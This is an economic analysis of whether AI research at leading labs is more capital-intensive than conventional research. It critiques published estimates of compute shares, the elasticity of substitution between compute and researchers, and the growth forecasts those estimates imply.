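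### Checking the factor of five

Besiroglu and colleagues don't show how they arrived at "roughly 5 times". The lowest vision estimate is 4.8 times the 6% for science and engineering, and the pooled estimate without a trend is 5.7 times that figure. These multiples compare capital's shares, but the ratio of capital to labour differs by more. If capital's share is s, a lab spends s/(1 − s) dollars on capital for each dollar of pay. This is 6 cents at a share of 6% and 52 cents at 34%, about eight times as much.

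| Conventional benchmark | Capital per dollar of pay | Multiple at 29% | Multiple at 34% | Multiple at 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University science and engineering, at 6% | $0.06 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| University physics, at 15% | $0.18 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Companies, 2023 | $0.10 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Companies, with purchased services as capital | $0.15 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.4 |

The multiples in the university rows are probably too high, because the calculation counts all spending except equipment as pay. If pay made up only half of university research spending, equipment at 6% of the budget would come to 12 cents per dollar of pay, and the multiple for the pooled estimate would fall from 8.2 to 4.3. The Belgian estimate implies multiples at least as high as those in the physics row.

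A factor of five is therefore a reasonable central figure, and it agrees best with the business data, which Besiroglu and colleagues didn't use. But the plausible range is about two to eight, and the statistical uncertainty in the vision estimates widens it further.

A more basic problem is that all these multiples compare what AI labs should spend with what conventional labs actually spend. Conventional labs may have too little equipment, perhaps because a grant pays for a student but not for a microscope. Their elasticities would then imply a higher capital share than their budgets show, and the true gap between AI and conventional research would be smaller. The low equipment share in computer science suggests that AI research may also have too little equipment. Comparing actual spending in both fields would avoid the mismatch.

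### What AI companies spend

Cunningham and colleagues cite the most direct estimate, by Cottier and colleagues (2024), that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest went to compute, developers spent $2 on capital per dollar of pay, nearly 20 times the 10 cents that American companies spend on research capital per dollar of pay. The capital share would be 67%, also far above the 29% to 44% from the vision papers.

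Company accounts suggest the same, although the available figures cover compute and not research pay. The table uses estimates of research compute from Epoch AI and from Denain and Wu to show how much each company would have had to spend on research staff for compute to make up a given share of the total.

| Company and period | Research compute | Pay that implies a 44% share | Pay that implies a 67% share |
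|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $11.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | $179 million | $71 million |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | $275 million | $108 million |

If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers in 2024, a share of 44% would mean that each cost an average of $3.2 million, while a share of 67% would mean $1.25 million. The lower figure is easier to believe, but AI researchers' pay has risen so much that the higher one is not absurd. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic are insufficient for even this rough calculation.

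Ignoring stock pay can greatly overstate a lab's capital share. If a lab spends $2 million on compute, $1 million on salaries and $1 million on stock for its staff, its capital share is 50%, but leaving out the stock would raise the figure to 67%. Stock makes up 19% of research pay in the official business statistics. It may well make up more at AI companies, so estimates based on salaries alone would exaggerate the difference between their capital share and that of conventional research.

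Renting also makes capital harder to separate from labour. A cloud bill covers the provider's electricity, technicians and profit as well as its chips. If a quarter of the bill pays for things other than equipment, a lab with a measured capital share of 67% has a true capital share of 60%. This problem affects the figures for conventional companies less, because more than half of their measured capital cost is depreciation on assets they own.

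The figures above count only compute for research. AI companies also use enormous amounts of compute to answer customers' requests, but that is a cost of production, like the electricity in a car factory. For example, a lab that spends $30 million on research pay, $60 million on research compute and another $60 million on compute for customers has a capital share in research of 67%. Including the compute for customers would raise that figure to 80%.

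One could argue that the final training run of a released model is production too. Excluding such runs would change little for OpenAI in 2024, since they were only about a tenth of research compute. With research pay at $2.5 billion, the share would fall from 67% to 64%.

Several things could explain why spending at these companies exceeds the share that the vision papers imply. The vision sample ends in 2021 and includes many university teams, and the best mix of inputs may have changed since then as compute became cheaper. The companies may also be spending more on compute than today's research alone would justify. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the money comes from investors rather than customers, so budgets reflect hopes about future models. Or the vision estimate may be too low. The spending data don't show which explanation is right, but they make it unlikely that the leading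 companies' capital share is anywhere near the 9% of conventional business research.

### Particle physics, chips and drug trials

An average can hide fields, such as particle physics, that may depend as heavily on capital as AI does. A hypothetical $5 billion accelerator that lasts 25 years and has to earn a 5% return costs about $355 million a year. If it occupies 3,000 scientists and engineers at $150,000 each, pay comes to $450 million and the capital share is 44%, the top of the range from the vision papers. The measured share would be much higher during construction, and a university's equipment budget might not include the accelerator at all.

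OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. That is more than the $3.1 billion that all US universities spent on physics research that year, and more than the $3.6 billion they spent on research equipment across all fields. Besiroglu and colleagues' 2022 statement that investments in deep learning were still small compared with those in large physics experiments is therefore out of date.

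Chip-making is capital-heavy for a different reason. Chip factories are extremely expensive, but they mostly make chips for sale, so only the equipment that engineers use to develop new processes belongs in the comparison. This distinction matters throughout industry, since only 4% of the $910 billion that American companies invested in domestic capital in 2023 was for research. Gowder, using data from 2015 to 2021, found much higher depreciation and materials costs in manufacturers' research than in other companies' research. But manufacturers' research is still mostly labor. For the research that others paid manufacturers to do in 2023, the costs in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* imply a capital share of only 5%.

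Drug trials are expensive but not especially capital-intensive. Much of the money goes to doctors, nurses and specialist contractors, who recruit patients and follow them for months or years. Companies in the NCSES survey received about $31 billion in 2023 for running trials on behalf of others. At universities, equipment accounts for 1.3% of spending on health sciences. A drug company that pays a contractor $100 million for a trial is buying mainly labour, although its accounts record the payment as a purchased service, not as wages.

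AI research at the leading companies is therefore more like particle physics than like the work of an average laboratory. The important difference is that AI companies can scale their equipment up or down from month to month, while physicists commit to an accelerator for decades.

### Quantity, share and elasticity

The claim is strongest if "capital-intensive" means a large amount of capital per researcher. American companies' research capital costs were about $26,000 per full-time-equivalent research worker in 2023. Even with an implausibly large research staff of 10,000, OpenAI would have spent $500,000 per person on research compute in 2024, about 19 times as much. The rapid growth of training compute also supports a claim about the quantity of capital, but not about its share of research budgets, because compute was getting cheaper at the same time.

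Measured by capital's share of spending, the evidence that AI research is more capital-intensive than conventional research is strong for the leading companies but less certain for the field as a whole. On any reasonable reading of the official statistics, capital accounts for at most about a quarter of spending on conventional business research, and probably close to a tenth. The leading AI companies probably spend half or more of their research budgets on compute. But a university group that adapts existing models on a few rented chips may have a capital share no higher than a chemist's, and such groups far outnumber the leading companies.

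The claim about elasticity is the weakest, and the argument about growth depends on it. If conventional companies minimise their costs and γ is between 0.28 and 0.4, a capital share of 9% implies that β is 0.03 to 0.04. The pooled vision estimates of β, 0.145 and 0.176, are about four to six times as high. But the conventional β here is inferred rather than measured directly, and some of the vision β reflects larger training runs rather than new ideas.

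Spending data can't fill this gap, because a share of 67% fits a β of 0.8 with a γ of 0.4 just as well as a β of 0.145 with a γ of 0.07.

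## Testing whether compute can replace researchers

The vision papers imply a compute share of about 34%, and spending at the leading AI companies suggests a share closer to 67%. Both figures reflect prices at the time, but compute keeps getting cheaper relative to wages, and labs respond by using more of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether compute's share of the budget rises or falls.

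The Cobb-Douglas equation sets σ to 1, so testing that value requires a more general equation. Economists usually choose a constant-elasticity function, in which σ can take any value from zero upwards:

R = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), with Ȧ = B R^λ A^θ.

R is research effort, α is the weight on compute, and λ is the percentage rise in new knowledge when effort rises by 1%. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas equation with β = αλ and γ = (1 − α)λ. If σ is 0, compute and researchers are useful only in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers.

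A lab that minimises its costs chooses

K/L = [α/(1 − α) × w/r]^σ,

where w is the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. The amount it spends on compute per dollar of pay is therefore proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1). The table shows what happens when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages.

| σ | Compute per researcher rises | Compute share, starting from 34% | Compute share, starting from 67% |
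|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 14% | 39% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 34% | 67% |
| 2 | 100-fold | 84% | 95% |

If the relative price of compute fell by 30% a year, this would take six and a half years. A share measured today could therefore be badly out of date within a decade unless σ is close to 1. The compute elasticity, β, would change too, because it equals λ times the compute share. With the pooled vision estimates, β would fall from 0.145 to 0.06 if σ is 0.5, and rise to 0.35 if σ is 2.

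### A test on the vision papers

Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether their data fit a σ of 1. They used a translog approximation, which adds a squared term to the original regression:

log(Ȧ/A) ≈ (θ − 1) log A + β log K + γ log L + ½βγ((σ − 1)/σ)(log L − log K)².

The squared term disappears if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, the term is negative, so projects with a lopsided mix of compute and skill do worse than the Cobb-Douglas equation predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated σ on 10,000 random resamples of each dataset. The estimates clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. They concluded that their estimates of capital intensity were, if anything, too low.

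Such precision is surprising with so few papers. Suppose the 96 image-classification papers were spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, with equally skilled teams. Random variation in their results would still leave a 95% interval for σ of about 0.75 to 1.5. For the 40 object-detection papers, which cover two orders of magnitude, the interval would start at about 0.3 and have no upper limit. (Both calculations divide the squared term by β + γ, which is necessary when the two don't add up to 1.)

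The choice of units could explain the tight clustering. In this regression, β and γ are the slopes at the point where K and L are the same number. If compute enters as a raw count of operations, perhaps 10¹⁹ for a typical run, and the human-capital score is near 1, that point is 19 orders of magnitude away from the data. At that distance, even a slight curve leads to enormous slopes. To get σ, one divides the coefficient on the squared term by the product of these slopes, so the estimate is close to 1 almost regardless of the true value. A true σ of 0.5 would give an estimate of about 1.01, and a true σ of 2 would give about 0.99. Dividing each input by its sample average before running the regression avoids the problem. Unless Besiroglu and colleagues did this or something similar, their test is uninformative.

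A properly scaled test would still not separate substitution from the effect of larger training runs. If every team trained the same method at a different size, the measured β would fall as compute rose, as in the earlier example. The regression would give a σ below 1 even though researchers had contributed nothing.

### Four labs from 2014 to 2024

The yearly data that Whitfill and Wu assembled on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek offer a different test. Taking logarithms of the formula for K/L gives

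log(K/L) = σ log(w/r) + constant,

so σ is the slope when one plots compute per worker against the price of labour relative to compute. Whitfill and Wu's tables report 27 observations, although the years they list for the four companies add up to 25.

Most of the inputs are rough. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu based compute prices on guesses about which chips each company was renting each year. To estimate research compute, they added up the training compute of each company's known models, repeated the previous year's figure when a company released no major model, and took a third of the total.

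This raw-compute version gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu worried that the compute a research team needs may depend on the size of the models it is trying to improve. They therefore tried a second version, in which the input is not compute but the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

N = xK/F.

F is the compute in the lab's final training runs, and x is the factor by which researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If they can trust a run at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms don't raise N, because they improve the experiments and the final run in the same proportion. Replacing K with N adds log F to the regression, and σ becomes −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would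 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The table gives both versions under various changes, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
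| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, but this is true only of the frontier-experiments column. In the raw-compute column, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to distinguish substitutes from complements. The standard errors are also unreliable, because Whitfill and Wu cluster them by company and there are only four companies.

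The estimate of 2.58 is probably too high. During this decade, labs learned that larger models work better, and they would have bought far more compute per researcher even at constant prices. Because compute was also getting cheaper, the regression attributes the whole increase to prices. The last row of the table is meant to address this kind of problem by using only the part of the relative price that follows local wages for skilled workers, which the labs don't control. But if those wages also rose steadily over the decade, the instrument doesn't remove the common trend.

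### Why the two estimates diverge

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and over the same period a lab's final training run and research compute each grow 1,000-fold while its staff grows 2.6-fold. Compute per researcher then rises 380-fold, which implies a σ of 2.58.

The result is very different if we count full-scale experiments instead of compute. Each experiment needs 1,000 times as much compute as before, at a tenth of the price, so its cost relative to wages has risen by a factor of 100. The lab can still afford the same number of experiments, but it has more staff, so experiments per researcher have fallen by a factor of 2.6. Such a small fall in response to a hundredfold rise in relative cost implies a σ of only 0.21. Researchers therefore look easy to replace with compute but almost impossible to replace with experiments, even though both estimates use the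 same history.

In this example, the number of experiments stays constant because research compute grows exactly as fast as the final run. The number is also constant in Whitfill and Wu's data, because they set K to F/3 for every company in every year, which makes N always x/3. They warn in a footnote that this could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong.

The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. If K is F/3, then

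log(K/L) = log F − log 3 − log L.

Once log F is an explanatory variable, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 then just means that, for a given F, headcount was 0.10% higher when the relative price of labour was 1% higher. Any set of companies whose hiring had little to do with compute prices would produce a σ near zero, whether or not their researchers needed frontier-scale tests. The high share of variation this version explains (98%) is also unsurprising. Whitfill and Wu argue that adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ if the raw-compute version is right, but with data constructed this way, it could.

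Later evidence contradicts the one-third ratio. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to things other than final runs, so the ratio of this compute to final-run compute was about 9 to 1 rather than 1 to 3. An error of the same size for every company and year would not matter, because it would only change the constant. But the ratio differs between companies, and the shares that Denain and Wu report imply about 7 to 1 at Z.ai and 3.4 to 1 at MiniMax. A change over time would matter most, and nobody has published the ratio for the earlier years. The table shows how such a change would affect the imaginary lab.

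| Change in research compute relative to the final run | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Falls to a third | 2.10 | 0.45 |
| None | 2.58 | 0.21 |
| Triples | 3.06 | −0.03 |

The ratio would have to fall 38-fold for the frontier-experiments version to give a σ of 1. Compute and researchers might therefore still be complements in that version after the assumption is corrected, but perhaps much weaker ones than Whitfill and Wu found. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

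### Small experiments or full-scale tests

The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues in detail that they can learn a great deal. A lab with more and better researchers could get more knowledge from the same chips by picking more promising ideas, designing better experiments, stopping failing runs early, speeding up its code and testing at smaller scale. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules out gains from testing at smaller scale because it assumes x is fixed. If extra researchers find ways to make smaller experiments informative, they are replacing compute, and x rises.

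Sceptics reply that some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, so a lab eventually has to test near full size. Forethought answers that if progress depended on near-frontier experiments, it should have slowed down, because the world can run far fewer of them now than it could ten years ago. Training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute.

This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but the number of researchers also grew over the same period, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the measured progress came from known methods that save more compute in larger runs. Discovery could have slowed without showing up in the efficiency figures.

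The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also help show how far small runs can be trusted. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale, so a lab that tested only at the smallest size would have undervalued the transformer. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the growing lead with models that are tiny by current standards, so a series of small runs can reveal a trend that a single run can't. It is less certain how far the trend continues, and a lab about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a final run will want to check.

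Labs' past choices may also make full-scale testing look more necessary than it is. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that work best with little compute. A lab with a fixed supply of chips might look for such methods, as academic groups already do to some extent. In that case σ would be higher over several years than over a few months.

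### Estimates from other industries

Without a reliable estimate for AI, many modellers borrow one from elsewhere. Forethought quotes Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and a range across studies equivalent to a σ of 0.45 to 0.87. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites 0.5 to 0.7 from a later version of Oberfield and Raval's work, and notes that this range concerns traditional capital, not AI.

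Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 for AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from an existing model of AI automation and applies to a different kind of substitution, between human researchers and the compute that runs AI workers. Tadepalli's model doesn't include experimental compute.

If σ is below 1 in the constant-elasticity function, even an unlimited number of researchers with a fixed amount of compute can multiply research effort only by α^(σ/(σ−1)). This ceiling would also eventually stop automated research from speeding itself up. With α at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 if σ is 0.5, about 6 if σ is 0.71, and 32 if σ is 0.83. Forethought considers any ceiling below 10 implausible because there are so many ways to use compute better, and concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

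That conclusion depends on a judgement about the ceiling, which depends on α, compute's initial share. If σ is 0.71, the ceiling is about 15 when α is 34%, but only 2.7 when α is 67%. A ceiling of at least 10 requires σ to be at least 0.77 if α is 50%, and at least 0.85 if α is 67%.

The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less confident. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but thought this labour could get far more out of the same compute. Their guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. If those figures were the most that unlimited labour could achieve, and α were 0.5, σ would be between 0.5 and 0.81. If the labour in the scenario were limited, σ would be higher.

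There are good reasons not to rely on the industrial figures. Forethought points out that labour per unit of capital often varies only about twofold in these studies, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. And the studies measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a factory would hardly gain as much from better workers using the same machines.

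### Recent evidence from labs and surveys

Changes in a lab's compute per researcher could provide evidence about σ. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's compute spending has grown 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Compute spending per employee therefore rose by 57% a year. If average pay rose more slowly, compute's share of the budget grew while compute got cheaper, as one would expect if σ is above 1. But the staff figures include people outside research, the compute figures may include serving customers, and investors' enthusiasm for larger models would have the same effect as a high σ.

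Press figures collected by Epoch AI allow a rough estimate of compute's share of research spending at Anthropic. The company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion had all been research pay, compute's share would have been 59%, although stock pay missing from the accounts could lower that. Ho and Whitfill guess a share of 59% to 75%. These figures make it unlikely that cheaper chips have already made the share low, but distinguishing a σ of 0.8 from one of 1.2 would require the same company's share in an earlier year.

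Cunningham and colleagues describe a July 2026 experiment in which METR tested AI labour directly by having agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and extra spending on it kept producing gains for much longer. This suggests that the agents could not yet replace skilled people. The experiment doesn't show whether compute could, because the agents' budget covered both their own running costs and their experiments, and the result comes from a single run.

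Surveys of researchers are harder to interpret. *Resource Democratization* describes an older survey of more than 500 participants, in which AI researchers worried more about talent and data than about compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that those who used the most compute were also the most concerned about lacking it. If everyone did the same kind of research and σ were low, the people with the least compute should feel the shortage most. Researchers with little compute probably choose questions that don't need it. This is also a form of substitution, but it changes what they discover.

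### A trial that would settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data will add little, and propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. To estimate σ as well as β, a lab would need four groups of projects: one with normal resources, one with more compute, one with more researchers, and one with more of both. The table shows the expected increase in gains for tenfold changes, using the pooled vision estimates as the starting point.

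| True σ | 10 times the compute | 10 times the researchers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 46% | 165% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% | 165% |
| 2 | 59% | 112% | 165% |

If σ is 1, the joint effect is the product of the two separate effects, 1.39 × 1.90, or about 2.65. If the inputs are complements, it is larger. With as much random variation as in the image-classification papers, a lab would need about 26 projects per group to have an 80% chance of telling a σ of 0.5 from 1, and about 85 per group to tell 2 from 1. Fourfold changes would require about 170 and 610 per group for the same two comparisons. Multiplying a human team by ten is rarely practical, so a trial of this size would probably have to use AI researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

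The trial should also vary the size of the model that each team is trying to improve. Suppose two teams have the same staff and compute, but one must deliver a method for a model whose final training run is ten times as large. Under Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version, the larger target would not affect how much that team discovers, whereas under the frontier-experiments version it would reduce discoveries as much as losing 90% of the team's compute. The lab would have to judge the methods by training full-size models with them, which, as Ho and Whitfill note, only a few organisations can afford.

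## Turning a capital share into a growth rate

Elasticities and capital shares describe only research. To forecast the growth of the whole US economy, Besiroglu and colleagues put the idea production function into a standard growth model, which divides the country's workers and machines between research and ordinary production. They set σ to 1 and calculated how fast the economy grows once it has fully adjusted.

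### Deriving the long-run growth rate

In this model K is the country's whole capital stock and L is its whole workforce. Fixed fractions of each, a_K and a_L, go to research, and the rest produce goods:

Y = [(1 − a_K)K]^κ [A(1 − a_L)L]^(1−κ).

Y is output, and κ is capital's exponent in production, usually about a third. Research follows the same equation as before:

Ȧ = B (a_K K)^β (a_L L)^γ A^θ.

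People save and invest a fixed fraction s of output, while a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year, so K̇ = sY − δK. The workforce grows at the same rate as the population, n.

Let g be the growth rate of knowledge on a balanced growth path. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, which is constant only if output and capital grow equally fast. The goods equation implies that output grows at κ times the growth rate of capital plus (1 − κ) times (g + n), so both output and capital must grow at g + n.

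Dividing the research equation by A shows that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to K^β L^γ A^(θ−1). It stays constant only if growth in the inputs exactly offsets the drag from existing knowledge:

β(g + n) + γn = (1 − θ)g.

Solving for g gives the long-run growth rate,

g = (β + γ)n / (1 − β − θ).

If β is 0.2, γ is 0.4, θ is 0.5 and the population grows by 1% a year, g is 0.6%/0.3, or 2% a year. Output per person also grows by 2%, and total output by 3%.

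*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same growth rate in a more general model, where research capital is a yearly flow of spending and old knowledge becomes obsolete. It also proves that the model has only one balanced growth path unless β + θ = 1.

### How the loop multiplies population growth

The formula can be understood as a series of rounds. With the numbers above, population growth of 1% directly adds (β + γ)n, or 0.6 percentage points, to the growth of knowledge. Each extra 1% of knowledge then adds another 0.7%. θ contributes 0.5%, and β contributes 0.2% because higher output pays for more research equipment. The rounds sum to 0.6 + 0.42 + 0.29 + ... = 2%. If research capital grew only as fast as the population, the feedback would be 0.5 instead of 0.7, and growth would be 1.2%.

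β thus appears twice in the formula. In the numerator it increases the effect of population growth, and in the denominator it strengthens the feedback. Besiroglu and colleagues' proposition follows directly. Suppose a new research technique raises β, lowers γ by no more than it raises β, and leaves β + θ below 1. Then β + γ doesn't fall and 1 − β − θ gets smaller, so g must rise, and it stays higher permanently.

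The condition is stricter than necessary. Long-run growth rises as long as γ falls by less than (g + n)/n times the rise in β, where g is the old growth rate. If g starts at 0.9% and n is 1%, growth still rises when γ falls by almost 1.9 times as much as β rises.

The saving rate, the research efficiency B and the fractions of capital and labour in research no longer appear in the formula. Changing them alters the level of output but not its long-run growth. Le Van and colleagues call this the central implication of semi-endogenous growth. Deep learning therefore raises long-run growth only if it changes the exponents. A technique that made every project 10% more productive would raise B, which would boost growth only temporarily.

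### Reproducing the forecast

To make a forecast, Besiroglu and colleagues needed values for θ and γ. They reviewed earlier studies, whose estimates of γ range from 0.10 to 0.85 and whose estimates of θ range from 0.02 to 1.44, and settled on a γ of 0.4 and a θ of 0.5. They then chose the β that makes the capital share match the computer-vision result, which is

β = γ × share / (1 − share).

For the pooled share of 34%, β is 0.209. With n at 1%, growth is 0.609%/0.291, or 2.1% a year. The pooled share of 37% gives a β of 0.236 and growth of 2.4%. The same steps reproduce the forecasts for all six versions of the vision regression. The last column of the table gives the growth rates from putting the estimated β and γ straight into the formula.

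| Vision estimate | Capital share | β if γ is 0.4 | Forecast growth | Growth with estimated β and γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, no trend | 31% | 0.180 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Image classification, trend | 29% | 0.160 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Object detection, no trend | 41% | 0.280 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Object detection, trend | 44% | 0.317 | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Pooled, no trend | 34% | 0.209 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
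| Pooled, trend | 37% | 0.236 | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Besiroglu and colleagues prefer the pooled estimates. They compare productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year with the US average of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021, and conclude that widespread use of deep learning in research could raise productivity growth 1.7- to 2-fold.

### Where the acceleration comes from

The forecast uses only the ratio of β to γ from the vision data. The pooled estimates of β itself are 0.145 and 0.176, but the forecast replaces them with values 34% to 44% higher because it raises γ to 0.4 while keeping the capital share fixed.

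The estimated γ may be unreliable because the human-capital score has no natural unit and is probably noisy. But if γ really is 0.4 and the estimates of β are right, the capital share is 27% to 31% rather than 34% to 37%, and growth is 1.5% to 1.8%.

Holding γ at 0.4 also means the forecast assumes that research becomes more responsive to its inputs overall, as well as more dependent on capital. If conventional research has a capital share of 5%, its β is 0.021, and a 1% increase in both inputs raises the flow of new knowledge by 0.42%. After the switch to deep learning, the same increase raises it by 0.61% to 0.64%. Capital shares provide no evidence for this change because they depend only on the ratio of β to γ, not on their sum.

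Keeping β + γ fixed isolates the effect of the share. The table does this with θ at 0.5 and n at 1%, starting from either the 5% share or the 20% that Douglas and Verstyuk found for research organisations in US national accounts.

| Starting share | Growth before | Growth after, γ fixed at 0.4 | Growth after, β + γ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.1% to 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.25% | 2.1% to 2.4% | 1.5% to 1.6% |

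Starting from 5%, about three quarters of the predicted acceleration comes from the higher total and the rest from the shift towards capital. Deep learning might raise the total by making research more responsive to its inputs, for example by reducing duplication. But the pooled vision estimates of β and γ add up to 0.42 or 0.47, so they give little support to a total of 0.61 or more.

Besiroglu and colleagues write that current capital shares imply productivity growth of 0.5% to 1.3%, in line with recent US experience, but the lower figure does not fit their formula. With θ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, the formula gives 0.8% even if research uses no capital. The shares they quote for today's research fields, 3% to 20%, correspond to growth of about 0.8% to 1.3%. Growth of 0.5% would require a negative β, which would mean that equipment hinders research.

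### What to compare the forecast with

The historical average of 1.2% comes from an official series for total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. In the growth model, A multiplies labour only, so when A grows by 2.1%, total factor productivity grows by (1 − κ) × 2.1%, or 1.4% if κ is a third. Measured the same way as the historical series, the forecast is 1.4% to 1.6%, about 1.2 to 1.3 times the average instead of 1.7 to 2 times.

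Output per hour needs no conversion because it grows at the same rate as A on the balanced growth path. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output per hour in the US private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2025. A forecast of 2.1% to 2.4% is only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points higher.

Yet past growth isn't a good baseline either, because much of it came from changes that can't continue forever. Jones estimates that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 points of this. The rest came from rising education, more women in paid work, a growing fraction of people in research, and better use of talent. Each of these has a limit. The fraction of people in research, for example, can't exceed 100%. As these changes reach their limits, growth should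 slow even if research methods stay the same.

The fairest comparison is between the formula's own results before and after the switch. If the capital share starts at 5%, growth becomes 2.4 to 2.7 times as fast under the study's method, and 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast if β + γ stays fixed. These ratios don't depend on n or on how one measures productivity, but they do depend on θ.

### Other values of θ and population growth

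The table varies θ and n. Unless stated otherwise, γ is 0.4 and the share after the switch is 34%.

| θ | 5% share, n = 1% | 34% share, n = 1% | 34% share, n = 0.5% | 34% share, n = 0 | 34% share, n = 1%, β + γ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 2.7% |
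| 0.8 | 2.4% | no steady rate | no steady rate | no steady rate | 7.6% |

The choice of θ affects the growth estimate more than anything the vision data can settle. The study's value, 0.5, is lower than most of the estimates it reviewed, but evidence on the whole US economy suggests an even lower value. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues' data imply that long-run growth is about a third of population growth. With a γ of 0.4 and a capital share of 5%, that requires a θ of about −0.3. (Jones derives a θ of −2 from the same data, but with a research elasticity of 1.) In the row for a θ of −0.3, the switch to deep learning adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by the study's method, and less than 0.1 if β + γ stays fixed.

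Growth is proportional to population growth, n, so halving n halves the forecast. Jones warns against applying the model to a single country's population, because countries use each other's ideas. The relevant n is population growth across all the countries whose research Americans draw on, which could be higher or lower than 1%.

With a constant population and β + θ below 1, growth slowly fades to zero. If capital keeps pace with output, the growth rate halves after 1/[(1 − β − θ)g] years, where g is the initial rate. Starting from 1% with a capital share of 34%, this takes about 340 years if θ is 0.5 and about 90 years if θ is −0.3. Jones shows in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that knowledge stops growing altogether if the population shrinks, a result he calls the Empty Planet. A higher β would raise the level at which knowledge stops growing.

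### How long the change would take

The formula gives the speed of an economy that has finished adjusting, and adjustment may take centuries. Jones derives the time an economy needs to cover half the distance between its old growth rate and its new one. Adapted to a model with research capital, his result is

half-way time = ln(1 + new rate/old rate) / [(β + γ)n].

For a rise from 0.9% to 2.1%, this is about 200 years. After 30 years, growth would have risen from 0.88% to just 0.97%. The process is slow because each round of the loop depends on gradual growth in knowledge and population.

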